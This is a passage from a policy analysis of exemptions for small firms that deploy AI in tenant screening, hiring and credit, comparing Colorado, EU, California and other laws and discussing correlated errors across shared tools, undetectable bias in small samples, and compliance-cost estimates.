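Crenshaw also objects to the draft's presumption that a tool materially influenced a decision if its output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision matches it. The deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it also applies when a careful reviewer agrees with an accurate tool. That is true, but without some presumption a firm could avoid the whole act by asserting that its agent would have refused the applicant anyway, which a small firm will find easy to claim but hard to document.

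Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Until 2030, if the state thinks a violation can be fixed, it must give the firm 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A small landlord that has never heard of the act seems to have little to fear in the first year, though Crenshaw points out that the attorney general's promise is not binding.

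Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 act was still going on in October. It is unclear how much of the challenge carries over to the new act, which no longer contains the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

### The EU varies the fines, not the deployer's duties

Most of the AI Act's deployer duties apply to anyone who uses a high-risk system. These systems include tools for recruitment, credit scoring, and access to education or public benefits. Article 26 requires their deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. These duties are the same for a five-person recruitment agency as for a bank.

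The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but does not name private letting. The property manager's tool therefore probably counts as high-risk if it scores applicants' ability to pay. A tool that looked only at eviction records would be harder to classify.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from certain deployers: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The requirement depends on the deployer's role and how it uses AI. A small lender that scores borrowers has to write an assessment, while a manufacturer with 10,000 staff that ranks job applicants does not. These criteria reflect the stakes for the person affected somewhat better than headcount does, though it is odd that a job applicant gets less protection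 than a borrower.

The maximum fine depends on the firm's size. A large firm that breaks Article 26 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A property manager with a turnover of €8 million could therefore be fined at most €240,000.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the duties in Article 26 unchanged. It extended some of the advantages of small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. Most of these advantages help developers, such as a shorter form for technical documentation and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where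 firms test new systems under supervision. A small mid-cap that only deploys AI gets little apart from a lower cap on fines, which, unlike the cap for small and medium-sized firms, does not cover fines for prohibited practices.

Two of the changes help deployers of every size. The Act had required them to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The Regulation's preamble justifies this partly by the burden on smaller enterprises, but the change also helps the largest banks. The second change lets deployers that must write an Article 27 assessment refer to, or copy in, the relevant parts of an impact assessment they have already made under data protection law.

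The most important change for the next few years is that the duties for the listed high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Until then, neither a small recruitment agency nor a bank has to meet them. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

Some deployers will remain free of the Article 26 duties even after the start date. The Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market before then only if its design later changes significantly, and the preamble extends this to new copies of the same model. On that reading, a letting agent could buy a tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and owe none of these duties, provided the developer had not changed the design. How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change, since developers update most software constantly. Systems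 intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

### California exempts small businesses through its privacy act

California's ADMT rules also start on 1 January 2027. They have no small-firm exemption of their own, but they apply only to businesses that the California Consumer Privacy Act already covers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the Act's three thresholds. The Act covers a business if its annual gross revenue exceeds about $28 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or if it makes more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The rules do not apply to a firm that meets none of these thresholds.

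Suppose the property manager's 4,000 flats let for an average of $2,000 a month and it keeps 8% of the rent as its fee. Its revenue is about $7.7 million, well below the first threshold, and it is unlikely to reach either of the others. If the same firm owned the flats, its revenue would be $96 million and the rules could apply.

The 100,000-person threshold counts people whose data a business buys, sells or shares, rather than people affected by its decisions. An online shop that shares its visitors' details with advertisers may pass it without making any consequential decisions. Lawmakers chose these thresholds for a privacy act, where they are reasonable, and the ADMT rules use the same ones.

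A covered business must give applicants notice before it uses ADMT, explain on request how the tool processed their information, and offer either a way to opt out or, in many cases, an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Applicants to exempt firms don't get these protections under the rules. Large firms can also avoid these requirements, because the rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a tool if a human reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Colorado's act also covers tools that guide or assist a decision, as long as they materially influence it, and it applies to non-profit organisations.

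### Illinois, New York City and federal pre-emption

Two earlier laws on AI in hiring cover small employers. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it for decisions such as hiring or promotion. The act generally applies to anyone with one or more employees in the state for at least 20 weeks of the year.

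New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, sets no minimum number of staff either, so on paper it applies to a café with six staff. Before an employer uses software that substantially assists or replaces its judgement in hiring or promotion, it must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. These duties are heavier than anything Colorado now requires, but an employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit based on other employers' data, so a small firm does not always have to commission its own.

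Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, likewise has no exemption for small deployers, but it requires little of private ones. It prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent.

An AI law can also inherit a size limit from another law. According to Mills, a Connecticut act that began to apply in October 2026 requires employers to state in their mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. Federal law requires those notices only from employers with 100 or more workers, so most smaller employers will not have to make the disclosure.

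Federal law could override all these state and city laws. The White House criticised Colorado's 2024 act in an executive order, and the Justice Department then intervened in the xAI case. But an executive order cannot override a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. On 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California requirements to start on 1 January. If Congress overrode them, it would remove the duties of both large and small deployers, unless it wrote new ones.

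### What still binds an exempt firm

A firm that is exempt from an AI law is still subject to other laws. Colorado's new act explicitly provides that neither using automated decision-making technology nor complying with the act is a defence to a discrimination claim.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is probably the most useful of these other laws for the rejected tenant in the United States. A landlord of any size who rejects her because of a tenant-screening company's report must tell her so, name the company, and explain that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. She may find the eviction filing in the report. The Act does not require advance notice, an explanation of how the tool weighed the filing, or a human review. The notice duty may not apply if the landlord used its own software without a report from an outside company.

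Discrimination law covers the outcome of a decision however the firm reached it, but US federal discrimination law also has size thresholds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, applies to employers with at least 15 employees, as does the employment part of the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act applies to employers with at least 20. If a ranking tool marks down older applicants and women, a 58-year-old woman rejected by an employer with 18 staff could bring a federal claim for sex discrimination but not for age discrimination.

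The Civil Rights Act of 1866 bars race discrimination in contracts, including employment, and has no minimum employer size. But the claimant has to prove intent, so the law is poorly suited to cases where an employer didn't know the tool it bought was biased.

State discrimination laws often cover employers too small for federal law. Colorado's and Illinois's apply to employers with even one employee, and California's generally applies to those with five or more. How much an exemption from an AI law hurts a job applicant therefore depends partly on where she lives. In a state that copies the federal thresholds, an employer with 12 staff may be exempt both from explaining its decision to her under AI law and, in most cases, from discrimination law.

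Housing law measures size by the building and the owner. The federal Fair Housing Act exempts owner-occupied buildings with up to four homes from most of its rules. It also exempts some single-family houses let without an agent by a private owner who has no more than three. Neither exemption would help the property manager with 4,000 flats. Most landlords who qualify are letting the other half of a duplex, but they can buy the same screening report. Lending has no comparable gap, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to small creditors as well as large ones.

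EU data protection law gives people rights over fully automated decisions with serious effects, whatever the size of the firm. It protects them less when a human makes the final decision after seeing a score, which is how most screening tools work.

The table compares these laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Measure of size | Duties lifted for small deployers | Duties kept |
|---|---|---|---|
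| Colorado, 2024 act (repealed before it took effect) | Fewer than 50 full-time equivalent staff, with conditions | Risk programme, impact assessment, website statement | Reasonable care, notice, reasons for refusal, correction, appeal, report of discrimination |
| Colorado, 2025 bill (not adopted) | Fewer than 250 employees, or revenue under $5 million | All | None under the act |
| Colorado, 2026 act (from January 2027) | None | None | Notice, explanation, correction, records, human review where commercially reasonable |
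| EU AI Act (listed high-risk uses from December 2027) | EU definitions of small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps | None, but lower maximum fines | All Article 26 duties; impact assessment for certain roles and uses |
| California ADMT rules (from January 2027) | About $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or over half of revenue from data | All, for firms below all three thresholds | None under these rules |
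| Illinois Human Rights Act | One employee | None | Notice, no discriminatory effect |
| New York City Local Law 144 | None | None | Bias audit, published summary, notice |
| Title VII and Americans with Disabilities Act (employment) | 15 employees | Federal ban on the discrimination each covers | 1866 statute on intentional race discrimination; state law |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | 20 employees | Federal ban on age discrimination | State law |
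| Fair Housing Act | Owner-occupied buildings with up to four homes; some single-family houses let without an agent | Most of the ban on housing discrimination | Ban on discriminatory adverts; 1866 statute on race; state law |

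## What harms can go unprevented or unseen when small deployers are exempt?

Nobody has shown that exempting small deployers from an AI law caused harm, partly because few such exemptions have taken effect. An exemption could still let harm through in four ways. Small firms may check AI output poorly, many firms may repeat one tool's mistake, a firm may deal with too few people to notice a bias, and a firm with hardly any staff may affect many people. Researchers have measured repeated mistakes directly in AI models. The evidence on poor checking comes from court records that fit more than one explanation, the evidence on staff numbers comes mostly from one company, and the argument about unnoticed bias rests on arithmetic.

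### Weak checking

US court records are an unusually good source of evidence on professionals who trust AI output without checking it. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which the court or the opposing side blamed AI for errors of this kind in a lawyer's filing. The cases involved 129 law firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only 11 firms had more than 25 lawyers.

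The 90% figure means little without knowing what share of law firms are small. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices" but gives no percentage. Across the American economy, 95% of employers have fewer than 50 staff. If law firms are similar in size to other businesses, small practices would make up about nine-tenths of a sample in which every firm had the same chance of appearing.

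But each large firm files many more briefs, so if every brief carried the same risk, large firms would make up a larger share of the cases than of firms. Testing this would require comparing each size class's share of the cases with its share of court filings, which Pfefferkorn's data don't include. The type of work matters too. The errors came from the plaintiff's lawyers in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%, and small practices may do more of the work in which these errors occur.

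An exemption cannot have caused these mistakes, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file. Dozens of the cases date from after July 2024, when the American Bar Association issued formal guidance on generative AI. Pfefferkorn attributes the errors largely to heavy caseloads and too little support, which would be familiar problems for a busy letting agent. The study is therefore some evidence that small firms struggle to check AI output, but also that a duty to check does not fix the problem.

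The problem also occurred with specialist products. Of the 34 cases that identified a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved LexisNexis, both of which sell legal research to professionals.

Pfefferkorn left out another 160 cases in which people without a lawyer had filed the false citations, so most of the American cases in the database involved no law firm. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson count more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and find the number rising among both lawyers and people who represent themselves. The problem seems to come more from a shortage of time and expertise than from anything peculiar to small firms, although such shortages are likely to be worst in small firms.

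There is some evidence that small firms check what AI produces. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The workers said that most of the effort went into making an AI draft good enough to show a client. They checked drafts against the standards of their field, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and did not use AI for some tasks. The researchers note that in a small business the person who uses the tool often also answers to the client for the result, which is a strong reason to be careful.

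These interviews took place in 2023, the sample is not representative, and people tend to describe their own work favorably. The bigger problem in applying them to consequential decisions is that they cover work for paying clients, who can complain about it, while a rejected tenant is not the property manager's client. If the tool wrongly gives her a low score, the flat goes to someone else, the owner still gets the rent, and the firm may never learn of the mistake. A judge or opposing lawyer may check a lawyer's citations, but no one on the applicant's side sees the tenancy score. Checking is therefore probably weaker there than in the courts, though no study has measured this.

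### Correlated error

A tenant who is turned down by one careless landlord can apply to another, but this helps her much less if the next landlord uses the same tool. Correlated error is the same mistake made by many firms at once because they use the same system. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one model.

Suppose ten landlords each turn away one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten turn away a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all follow the same tool, the chance is one in ten. Each landlord's error rate is the same in both cases, so no landlord could tell from their own records which case applied.

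Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. In their model, firms hire in turn from the same pool of candidates. If the second firm relies on its own judgement, it reassesses everyone the first firm passed over and may spot someone good, but if it uses the same ranking as the first firm, it takes the next name on the list. Each firm may still prefer the shared ranking because it is more accurate than its own staff, yet both can end up with worse hires than if neither had used it.

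Using different models does not fully solve this, because different models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may be getting worse as models improve.

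Two copies of the same model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. With a correlation of ρ, a group of N forecasters is equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, or 1.4 for ten agents with a correlation of 0.68. A market of ten such agents was right 68% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70%.

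*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the measured correlation between models depends on the baseline chosen for how independent models would behave, and on which models and questions are included. The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, careful people working separately would also tend to choose it. The excess agreement that Kim and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the questions and overstate how much the models have in common. This criticism is weaker when many landlords buy the same product, because an applicant with the same file will usually get the same score from each of them.

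Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models to rate real résumés against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3% if 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, and 75% if all the firms had used the same ranking.

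A high rate of exclusion doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Twenty perfect judges looking for the same thing would also agree with each other and leave 75% of applicants without an interview. But the rate does show how much an applicant loses if the shared ranking is wrong about her.

Monoculture may help applicants on average. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that firms will hire a similar number of people either way, while applicants who place high in the shared ranking get several offers and can choose between them. The same reasoning applies to flats, since every flat still goes to someone. But that choice doesn't help the tenant with a dismissed eviction case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that, in Peng and Garg's model, monoculture also makes outcomes more variable, especially for high-risk individuals.

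None of this is specific to small firms, but they may be more exposed, since a bank can build its own credit model and a property manager with 30 staff will almost certainly buy one. Colorado's repealed exemption could have added to the problem, because it applied only to firms that did not train a tool on their own data. That condition makes sense as a guard against amateurs modifying the tools, but it would have encouraged small firms to run identical ones.

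An impact assessment by each firm would do little about correlated error, because every firm would be describing the same product from within its own business. Human review could help much more. If each of the ten landlords had a reviewer who independently caught half of the tool's wrongful refusals, the chance that all ten refuse a good applicant would fall from one in ten to about one in 10,000. Real reviewers would do worse, because they see the same score and may defer to it. Still, exempting small firms from offering human review seems much more harmful here than exempting them only from the paperwork.

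### RealPage and many landlords on one system

The best-known case of many landlords relying on one system concerns how rents are set, not how tenants are chosen. RealPage is the largest American seller of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. It alleged that landlords who should have been competing were setting rents through "a common pricing model", with built-in rules that tended to push rents up.

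A renter who compared two buildings would have seen a price from each landlord, but not that the prices had a common source. Finding that source required looking across landlords at the software and the data behind it.

Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models only on data that is at least a year old and not from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. Renters also brought a class action. Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, puts the settlement fund at $359,925,000 and says the settling defendants deny wrongdoing. A federal judge has since given that settlement final approval, though a lawyer quoted by Strupp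 (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, called it "not the final word necessarily" on pricing by algorithm.

The RealPage case is weak evidence against small-firm exemptions. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* describes the landlords in the class action as "dozens of corporate landlords", and most size thresholds would presumably have covered them. The firms were also accused of agreeing to share data and align their prices, which differs from a tool making the same unintended error everywhere. Antitrust law dealt with the alleged conduct without any AI statute, by changing the software for all of RealPage's customers at once.

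One term of the settlement concerns smaller landlords. A property with less than two years of its own data may use data from another owner's property, if the other property is in a different metropolitan area and RealPage does not give the same data to different owners in one area. The Justice Department says this lets smaller or less established owners use the software without aligning their prices. Small firms have less data, so they depend more on what the developer supplies. Without a rule like this, they could end up with the same inputs as well as the same model.

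### Bias that one firm cannot detect

A careful small firm can easily miss a real bias. Suppose a firm uses a tool to screen 200 applicants, 160 from one group and 40 from another. The tool passes 80 of the 160 (50%) and 16 of the 40 (40%), a gap of ten percentage points.

The standard error measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 40), or about 8.7 points, so the gap is 1.15 standard errors. A tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Statisticians usually call a gap significant only if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance only one time in 20.

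Suppose 100 firms use the same tool with the same results. The gap is still ten points, but the standard error is ten times smaller because there are 100 times as many applicants. The gap is now 11.5 standard errors, so chance is no longer a serious explanation. Across the 100 firms, 400 more people from the smaller group would have passed if the tool had passed them at the other group's rate.

The last column of the table gives the chance of finding a significant gap if the tool's true pass rates are 50% and 40%.

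| Firms pooled | Applicants | Expected gap, in standard errors | Chance of finding a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.15 | 21% |
| 3 | 600 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 11.5 | Almost 100% |

A large firm with 1,200 applicants would probably find the bias by itself. About four in five firms with 200 applicants would test their tool honestly and find no significant bias. Ending the exemption and making every small deployer write its own assessment would therefore not solve the problem, and the assessments might give false reassurance.

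Those assessments would be more useful if someone collected them. About 21 of the 100 firms would report a significant gap, nearly all in the same direction, whereas a fair tool would produce about five such reports, split between both directions. Even a one-line result from each firm would be enough to raise suspicion. Combined figures from six firms would reveal the gap about as well as one large firm's.

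Pooling results across firms can show a gap between groups even when no firm treats them differently. Suppose one landlord accepts 80% of applicants from each group and gets 90 from group A and 10 from group B, while a stricter landlord accepts 20% from each and gets 10 from group A and 90 from group B. In the combined figures, 74% of group A and 26% of group B succeed. Comparing the groups within each firm before combining the gaps avoids this error. Any comparison also requires knowing each applicant's group, which landlords often don't ask about. Even a highly statistically significant gap rules out only chance. The tool may be unfair, or the groups may differ in something relevant, such as income.

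The numbers here are invented, and no published study seems to have found a bias in an AI tool by pooling small deployers' records. The statistical reasoning is sound, but it is uncertain how often small deployers share a tool with a bias this large.

### Few staff and many customers

The telehealth seller Medvi, which markets weight-loss drugs and other medicines online, is the clearest example so far of a company with very few staff and many customers. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it had two full-time employees, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother, and 250,000 customers by the end of 2025. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* gives its 2025 sales as $401 million, with $1.8 billion projected for 2026.

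Medvi has fewer employees than almost any letting agency. A company like it could have qualified for Colorado's old exemption, and the unsuccessful 2025 bill would have exempted it from the whole act. It would easily exceed the revenue threshold above which California's rules apply. But it might still meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm, which lets a firm exceed the turnover limit if its balance sheet stays below a separate limit. A company with high sales and few assets could therefore keep that status for a long time.

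In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter over claims that falsely suggested it made the drugs itself and that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. Buntz searched for the company's name and found more than 5,000 active Facebook and Instagram ads, many under the names of apparently invented doctors. Plaintiffs in a California class action accuse Medvi of benefiting from spam emails.

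Gallagher replied that the company had never received a letter from the FDA and that the website in question belonged to an affiliate, a marketer that earns a fee for sending customers. Harrison Dupré points out in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that the letter was addressed to Medvi LLC and that the company's main website had shown the same images of Medvi-branded bottles. The FDA sent 30 such letters on the same day, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*.

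The case shows that headcount can be a very poor guide to a firm's reach, but not that an exempt firm's AI made bad decisions about people. Medvi used AI to write code, produce advertising and answer customers. According to its website, clinicians at another company, OpenLoop Health, decide whether to prescribe. Most deployer duties would not apply to misleading adverts, whatever the advertiser's size.

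AI is also only part of the reason Medvi needed so few employees. It hired contract engineers and outside agencies, and relied on OpenLoop and a second platform, CareValidate, for doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Companies outsourced this kind of work long before chatbots existed. A headcount that included everyone who worked on Medvi's orders would be much higher, though no threshold in current AI law is based on such a count.

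Outsourcing can expose even small firms to correlated error, because a failure at a shared supplier can reach the customers of every firm that relies on it. A lawsuit against OpenLoop and a pharmacy, in which Medvi is not a defendant, describes Medvi as one of dozens of online storefronts that rely on OpenLoop. A hacker who broke into OpenLoop's systems in January 2026 claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients.

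Larger telehealth companies face similar accusations, so having few staff probably doesn't cause this sort of conduct. Perrone (2026), in *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?*, counts more than half a dozen cases that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought against telehealth companies under general consumer law. In November 2026 five states joined the FTC's suit accusing Hims & Hers, a much larger company, of sharing customers' health information (FTC, 2026). Hims & Hers disputes the claims.

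It is hard to find another company with as few staff as Medvi, as many customers and a similar record of complaints. The nearest parallel is NextMed, another seller of weight-loss programmes, which the FTC accused of using fake testimonials and hiding costs. The FTC's final order required the company and two executives to pay $150,000, but it does not give NextMed's staff numbers, so it is not evidence about headcount. One extreme case is weak grounds for abandoning headcount as a measure, but there will probably be more like it, because AI tools are making it easier to run a large business with a small staff.

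### Missing records

In the cases of the court filings, RealPage and Medvi, outsiders could find evidence. Judges publish their orders, and a French lawyer, Damien Charlotin, collected the ones about AI errors into the database that Pfefferkorn used. RealPage had documents and software that government lawyers could examine. Medvi's adverts were in a searchable public archive. But a refused tenancy leaves at most a score in the landlord's account and a short email to the applicant.

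If an exempt landlord keeps no record of an applicant's screening score, the applicant has less evidence to show a court, and nobody can combine her case with similar ones from other landlords. A regulator that saw no reports from small firms might conclude that they caused few problems and keep the exemption. American mortgage regulators created a similar gap in their data when they excused many smaller lenders from reporting their loans. No one has measured how many AI incidents go unrecorded because of a size threshold, and unrecorded incidents would be difficult to count.

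Requiring records from everyone, as Colorado's new act does, would not be enough, because a pattern across a thousand letting agencies becomes visible only when someone combines their records. It may be easier to start with the developer. If it runs the tool on its own servers, it already has the scores from all its customers, and a regulator could request them from one company instead of a thousand. But the developer may not know whether a landlord followed the score, whether anyone reviewed the refusal, or whether the court had dismissed the applicant's eviction case. Only the landlord can supply that information, and an exempt landlord has no duty to record it.

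## Why exempt small firms, and where should the line be drawn?

Some of the cost of following a rule is the same whether a firm judges 50 people a year or 50,000, but the rule's benefit depends on how many people the firm judges. This is the best reason to exempt small deployers, and it supports a threshold based on the number of decisions a firm makes much better than one based on its staff. The right level for the threshold is uncertain, because nobody has measured how much harm each duty prevents or how much of the cost firms could share.

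### The case for an exemption

The SBA Office of Advocacy objected in its *Comments on the Department of Justice's (DOJ) Request for Information* (October 2025) that the audits in some state AI laws "represent significant fixed costs small businesses cannot spread across large operational scales". Its examples of the problem include a small business that reported spending $516,000 to collect $191,000 of sales tax for states across the country.

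Small firms also lack specialists. A bank that buys a credit model already employs lawyers and compliance staff who can read the developer's documents and write an assessment. At the property management company with 30 staff, the owner or an agent would have to take time away from letting flats to do this, and would probably do it worse.

The last argument for an exemption is that rules may put small firms off useful tools. The Office of Advocacy warns that they may "avoid beneficial AI tools entirely". ITIF, a think tank that favours wider use of technology, reports in *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* that small and medium-sized American firms are only 47% as productive as large ones, compared with 60% in other advanced economies. If AI could narrow that gap, deterring small firms from using it would forgo those productivity gains. Applicants might also be worse off, because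 an agent who gives up a ranking tool and skims 200 applications instead is not obviously fairer than the tool was.

The evidence that rules deter adoption comes from surveys of business owners. Retail Dive reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 65% of small firms worried about compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 percentage points from 2024. In a letter to the Senate, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also wrote that 25% of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. ACT (2025), a trade association for small technology companies, reports the Chamber's figure as a quarter of the small businesses that don't use AI. If half of small firms don't use AI, ACT's version amounts to one small firm in eight, rather than one in four. Under either version, a concern that an owner reports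 in a survey may not be the reason the firm doesn't use AI.

Much of this also supports something other than an exemption. ACT and the Chamber want one national standard in place of many state laws, which would help an online shop with customers in 40 states but do little for a property manager whose flats are all in Denver. The Office of Advocacy's examples of threatened uses are scheduling, customer service, inventory and marketing, which most deployer duties would not cover. Finding out that a rule doesn't apply still takes time, so the complaint about uncertainty has some force. The office cites Colorado's 2024 act for its audit requirements without mentioning that the act exempted most deployers with fewer than 50 staff from its heaviest duties.

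### Compliance costs peak in mid-sized firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, which they would if fixed costs dominated. They classified 19,636 work tasks by whether they related to regulation, and used a federal survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulatory tasks. The average was 1.34% on their narrowest definition and 3.33% when they included tax compliance.

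The share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared firms within the same industry and state.

The fall above 500 employees supports the fixed-cost argument. Larger firms can hire compliance specialists and keep them busy. The share of compliance work that specialists do almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

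Among firms with fewer than 500 employees, the measured burden rises with size, and this seems to come mainly from the law itself. Trebbi and colleagues separated the effect of regulatory requirements from that of enforcement, and attributed 97% of the gap between the smallest and mid-sized firms to requirements. Small firms spend less partly because many rules already exempt them or require less of them. The finding therefore can't show that they would cope easily without exemptions, but it does undermine the claim that small firms bear the heaviest regulatory burden overall. The Office of Advocacy speaks for businesses with fewer than 500 employees, a group that includes both the firms with the lightest measured burden and firms close to the peak.

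The measure probably understates small firms' costs. It leaves out fees to outside lawyers and accountants, and the one-off cost of learning a new rule. In surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm with no compliance staff may well rely on them more than average. The measure may also miss paperwork that an owner does at night, since it assigns tasks by occupation. An older study by Hopkins, which they also cite, found that paperwork and tax compliance costs took up about twice as large a share of turnover in the smallest firms as in the largest.

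None of these data concern AI rules, but they suggest that setting an AI threshold at 50 staff would exempt the firms with the lowest measured burden and add to the costs of firms approaching the size at which that burden peaks.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

Opponents of AI regulation often quote a more specific figure for compliance costs. ACT, for instance, tells American lawmakers that, in an EU-funded study, compliance made up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system, and warns that such costs could stop small businesses from adopting AI.

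In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission before the AI Act became law, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the yearly cost of meeting five proposed requirements for one AI product. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The researchers counted about 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, then added the cost of bought data, security testing and part of a specialist's salary. The total was €29,277, or 17.22% of the €170,000 they assumed a typical AI system was worth.

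The percentage is therefore a yearly cost divided by an assumed price. It is also calculated for a firm that doesn't already do any of the required work. Most of the five requirements concern how a developer builds and tests a system, which a letting agent that subscribes to a ranking tool doesn't do.

This figure led to a much larger one in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the Center for Data Innovation. CEPS, the think tank that had led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) and guessed that Mueller had applied the 17% to all European AI investment. The numbers are consistent with that guess, since the study's higher forecast of that investment adds up to about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion. But the requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which the researchers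 took to be a tenth of the total. Their estimate for the same five years, after deducting work that firms already did, is about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with the cost of having systems checked before sale.

Mueller also wrote that a small or medium-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that this figure combines the cost of setting up a quality management system with the cost of running it for a year, and that only developers need one. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller defended including these systems in the estimate, while Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had them. This dispute is about developers' costs, so it doesn't settle what a deployer would pay.

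Applying the percentage to a deployer also gives a figure that is far too low, because the cost of complying depends on what the law requires and hardly at all on the price of the tool. Small American firms that bought AI in 2024 typically started by paying around $20 a month, or $240 a year. At 17.22%, the compliance cost would be $41, which would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time.

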